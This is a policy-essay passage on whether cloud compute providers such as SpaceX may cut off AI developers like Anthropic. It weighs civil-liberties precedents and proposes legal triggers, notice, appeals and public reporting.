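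Computing power is so scarce that even Google has had to rent it from a competitor. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reports that Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month until mid-2029, partly to meet demand from its cloud customers. A developer would probably need weeks or months to move a training run to another provider, and could lose its place at the frontier in that time.

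A provider acting alone still couldn't stop one of the largest developers. Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years, and its SpaceX contracts account for at most $84.5 billion of that, or about a sixth, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). If it lost SpaceX, it could move its most important training run to Amazon or Google and cut back on other work. A smaller developer is more vulnerable to losing a provider. Reflection, a start-up that builds open models, pays SpaceX $150 million a month, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). At $6 per chip-hour, that would rent about 34,000 chips, and few other companies could supply that many.

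Another provider would also have a strong financial reason to take the customer. Hosting 8chan brought a company little money and a lot of bad publicity, but a frontier training run could bring in tens of millions of dollars a month. Unless the law bound every provider, a customer refused by one company on safety grounds could take that business to another.

Cutting off compute is much less effective against a finished model. A copy of Kimi K3 fits on eight chips, so someone using it for crime could change hosts almost as easily as WikiLeaks did.

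### A landlord's right to take back the chips

Musk has claimed an enforcer's power over Anthropic. He wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) notes that this condition was not in the formal press release. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumes that Musk would decide what counted as harm and calls the deal a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

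SpaceX might not need to prove harm to take back its chips. Musk also said the company might want them back if compute became very scarce, though he promised a reasonable "off-ramp", according to Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*. When either side can end a contract with 90 days' notice, a provider can drop a customer for being dangerous, for being a competitor or out of dislike, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied.

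Anthropic has since obtained somewhat more protection against losing service. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. A longer commitment protects a developer from arbitrary withdrawal of service, but it would also delay a provider that had a good reason to leave, unless the contract separately allowed immediate suspension for dangerous conduct.

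### Who should judge a customer's conduct

Civil-liberties groups don't want infrastructure companies to judge whether lawful conduct is acceptable. After the Daily Stormer lost its suppliers, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, condemned the site's views but warned that companies and governments would soon use the same methods against other people. Cloudflare's experience gives this some support. The company said that after it dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments tried far more often to get it to drop human rights organisations.

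The usual reply is that customers have already agreed to contracts that forbid harmful use. Amazon, like any private company, may choose whom it serves, and a provider that knows a customer is planning violence shouldn't have to wait for a conviction. Microsoft's decision is a good example because it applied a specific rule to a specific use after an investigation. "Harm humanity" is a much worse rule because almost anyone could accuse a competitor's AI of it. A customer's consent also means less when only a few companies can supply what the customer needs.

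Free speech is a weaker objection to stopping a training run than to removing a website, because the developer can still say and publish whatever it likes. But fair treatment matters just as much for a training run, since a false accusation could set a developer back by months.

Pressure from officials also needs limits. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. Officials may still try to persuade companies, and a cloud company that wants government contracts and export licences may be easy to persuade. If officials had to put every request to cut off a customer in writing, a court could later decide whether a request was coercive.

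For AI, the clearest safeguard would be a law that specifies what triggers a suspension. For example, it could require providers to stop a large training run if the developer hadn't notified the regulator or had refused an inspection. A provider can check those facts much more easily than it can judge whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic, which supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

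Danger is harder to define in law, but a scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google could help. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak behind the June order would score low on the first measure. Companies that might face such orders shouldn't set the scale alone, but a regulator could adapt it and publish the score that would justify an order.

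Notice should include reasons, which Anthropic's letter in June did not give. In an emergency, the law could let a provider or regulator act immediately and explain itself within a day or two. Lawmakers can easily overlook customers whose provider cuts them off. Europe's rules on switching cloud providers, for example, protect a customer that wants to leave its provider but not one whose provider cuts it off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). It is also unclear whether the rules cover access to AI models.

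An appeal has to be fast, but a training run can be paused while it is heard, because developers regularly save their progress and can resume later. If a run on 25,000 chips stopped for ten days, about as long as the judge took to rule in Parler's case, the idle chips would cost $9–18 million at the rental prices used earlier. That is less than a tenth of the cost of the run, so a regulator could reasonably suspend it first and hear the appeal immediately afterwards. Switching off a model that millions of people already use would do more damage in ten days, which is a reason to require stronger evidence first.

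Whoever heard the appeal would also have to decide who keeps the half-trained model. When Amazon suspended Parler, it promised to preserve the company's data so that Parler could take it elsewhere. That was fair to a social network, but a developer that got its model back could finish training it with a less careful provider. A court might let the provider hold the model until the appeal ended, as long as the provider, which could be the developer's competitor, had no right to look at it.

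Public reporting would let people see how often companies and governments used these powers. The Santa Clara Principles, which civil-liberties groups and academics wrote for social networks in 2018, ask companies to publish how many posts and accounts they remove, to notify the people affected and to offer an appeal. Cloud companies could likewise report how many large AI customers they suspended, why, at whose request, and how many won their appeals. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous figure might identify the customer, so companies might have to withhold some details until the case was over.
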